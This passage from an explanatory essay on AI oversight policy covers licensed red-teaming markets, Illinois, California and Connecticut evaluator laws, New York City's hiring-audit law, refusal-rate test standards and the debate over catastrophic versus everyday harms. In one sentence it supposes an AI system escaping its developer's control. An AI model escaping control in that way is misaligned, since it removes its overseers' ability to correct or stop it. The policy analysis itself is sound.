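They also describe how a market could work for frontier models. A government would announce a date after which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that attackers can't use a model to help make biological weapons. At first the experts would have to judge what "high confidence" means, and they could add exact metrics as they learned more. If every licensed company really met the same standard, developers couldn't shop for the easiest test, so the companies would compete on price and convenience.

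Checking that private regulators meet the required standard is hard when the harm is a catastrophe. A government can count self-driving car accidents and compare regulators within a year or so, but catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a strict regulator leaves a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and a lenient one leaves 0.2%. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 99% under the strict regulator and 98% under the lenient one, so their records would almost certainly look the same. The expert group would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical skill that governments are assumed to lack.

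Hadfield and Clark acknowledge several of the dangers. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the American aviation regulator's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where governments relied on private checks and failed to supervise them. They also accept that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, there may not be enough work to support competing regulators. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, which has few large developers. They reply that overseeing five or ten private regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies, and that rivals would have a reason to expose one another's cheating. This argument applies better to hiring tools or bank software than to frontier models.

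Each state law has some of the parts of this plan. Illinois makes developers buy a service, but it doesn't license the sellers or set an outcome for them to achieve. California will designate evaluators but won't require developers to hire them. In Connecticut, officials approve outcomes that the evaluators propose, and participation is voluntary for developers. In all three states, an evaluator can report a problem or withhold its verification, but can't fine Larkfield or order it to change Heron. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July came closest to the plan, because it included both licences for evaluators and a requirement that developers hire them.

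### What happened when New York City required audits?

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 to deal with bias in hiring software. An employer that uses this software to screen candidates must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement until July because it was still writing the rules.

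The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women, the rates are 20% and 12%, and the women's impact ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. The calculation is easy and lets readers compare tools. But Local Law 144 covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the audit needn't cover age or disability. The audit also doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software without violating the law, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

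The larger problem was deciding who had to comply. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the software's score is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other, or can overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of the software meets any of these conditions. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided it didn't apply to them.

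Enforcement didn't settle the question either. The city relied largely on complaints, but candidates rarely know how an employer weighed a score. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

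Most employers never published any measure of bias, so a better measure wouldn't have fixed this. The city would have needed a clearer definition of who was covered and inspectors who could check employers' claims. An audit requirement can work before the audit methods are perfect, but only if someone can tell when an audit is missing.

The Illinois Act avoids part of the problem because it covers a handful of very large companies, so people will notice if Larkfield doesn't publish a report in 2028. The Act is vaguest about what the auditor should do. It requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few generally accepted standards. An auditor could do a superficial job and still argue that it met the requirement.

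### Should governments set standards early or late?

An early standard makes results comparable and gives evaluators steadier work. A group that expects ten companies to need the same audit every year can hire staff and build tools for it, but it can't plan if each company negotiates its own test and may cancel next year. Early rules can also keep a developer's own practice from becoming the standard simply because nobody else has written one.

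A government can write official tests quickly. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a technical committee soon turned them into exact tests. According to Hadfield and Clark, a developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

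Such a standard is clear, and a company can check in an afternoon whether its model passes. But a model that wrongly answers 25 of the 500 forbidden questions passes whether those answers are mildly rude or explain how to make a weapon. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the standard will affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

Waiting gives evaluators time to discover such faults, as the American institute did with AgentDojo. But governments can wait a very long time. Hadfield and Clark describe an international attempt to agree on common rules for medical devices that began in 1992 and still hadn't succeeded after 20 years. While governments wait, voters have no say in what level of risk is acceptable.

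Early standards can also favour established evaluators. Suppose accreditation costs $300,000 a year. To cover this, a firm that does 20 audits a year would have to add $15,000 to the price of each, while a newcomer that does two would have to add $150,000. Established groups are also more likely to help write the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Their knowledge is necessary, but they may think a good evaluation is the kind they already do.

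Setting standards late doesn't necessarily help new evaluators, since developers tend to choose ones they already know. A cheap licence with published criteria would help a good newcomer more than having no licensing at all. Illinois lets an auditor qualify with experience of either employing or contracting experts, which may make entry easier for small groups.

Governments can also settle the rules on access, conflicts of interest and publication early, and leave the tests easier to change. SB 813 partly follows this pattern because it requires the agency to review its criteria regularly and account for new technology.

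Governments can collect information even earlier. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with a national government before selling them. Developers would disclose, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of, but they wouldn't have to pass any tests. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly stop its use by suspending the registration. Officials would learn from the disclosures which tests developers already use, and could write better standards later. But the government would be relying on what developers say about their own models, so it would still need outside tests to check those claims.

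### Do the new laws neglect everyday harms?

Kalkar and colleagues object that plans for IVOs concentrate on catastrophes and on the companies that build frontier models. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic used a similar threshold for government action. If a recruitment tool built on Heron unfairly rejected 100,000 job applicants, the harm would fall below both thresholds.

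They argue that the need for an evaluation depends on how someone uses a model. An employer might use Heron to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening would justify hiring an IVO. The employer would learn little about either use from a finding about Heron in general. Two of them work at Humane Intelligence, which would gain business from a broader approach, but that interest doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

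Supporters of the narrow laws can reply that other laws already deal with discrimination, unsafe products and fraud, while few deal with an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A wider duty is less likely to overwhelm the small number of evaluators than these supporters might fear, because testing a recruitment tool requires different people from testing a frontier model for biological risks, and far more firms check ordinary AI products than test frontier models.

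The criticism applies to Illinois and the summer's federal bills more than to some other states. Connecticut's pilot covers personal injury, property damage and privacy harm, and California's definition of an IVO isn't limited to catastrophes. New York City had already required audits for an everyday harm, although few employers published one.

Tests for everyday harms are also easier to standardise than tests for catastrophic ones. Wrongful rejections and misidentified faces happen often enough for a tester to count them and for a second tester to repeat the count. NIST could measure errors in face recognition because it had millions of photographs and knew who was in each one. Evaluators have no comparable data for checking their tests of catastrophic AI risks, yet the laws made outside checks compulsory for those risks first.
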